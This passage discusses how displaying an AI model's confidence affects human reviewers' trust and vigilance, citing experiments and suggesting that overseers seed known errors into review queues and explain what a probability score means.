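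Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Trust fell sharply when the answer was wrong, especially if the display had shown high confidence. The experiment measured impressions of a single answer, so it doesn't show whether a display helps people catch errors over many cases.

Displaying the model's probability could even make reviewers less careful. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a 7-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. If that confidence leads reviewers to check less, they will miss more of the errors that the model is most sure about. An overseer can test this by mixing known errors into the review queue and comparing how many of them reviewers catch with and without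 the display. The display should also say what the probability refers to and give the record behind it, for example "90 of the last 100 answers with this score were right".
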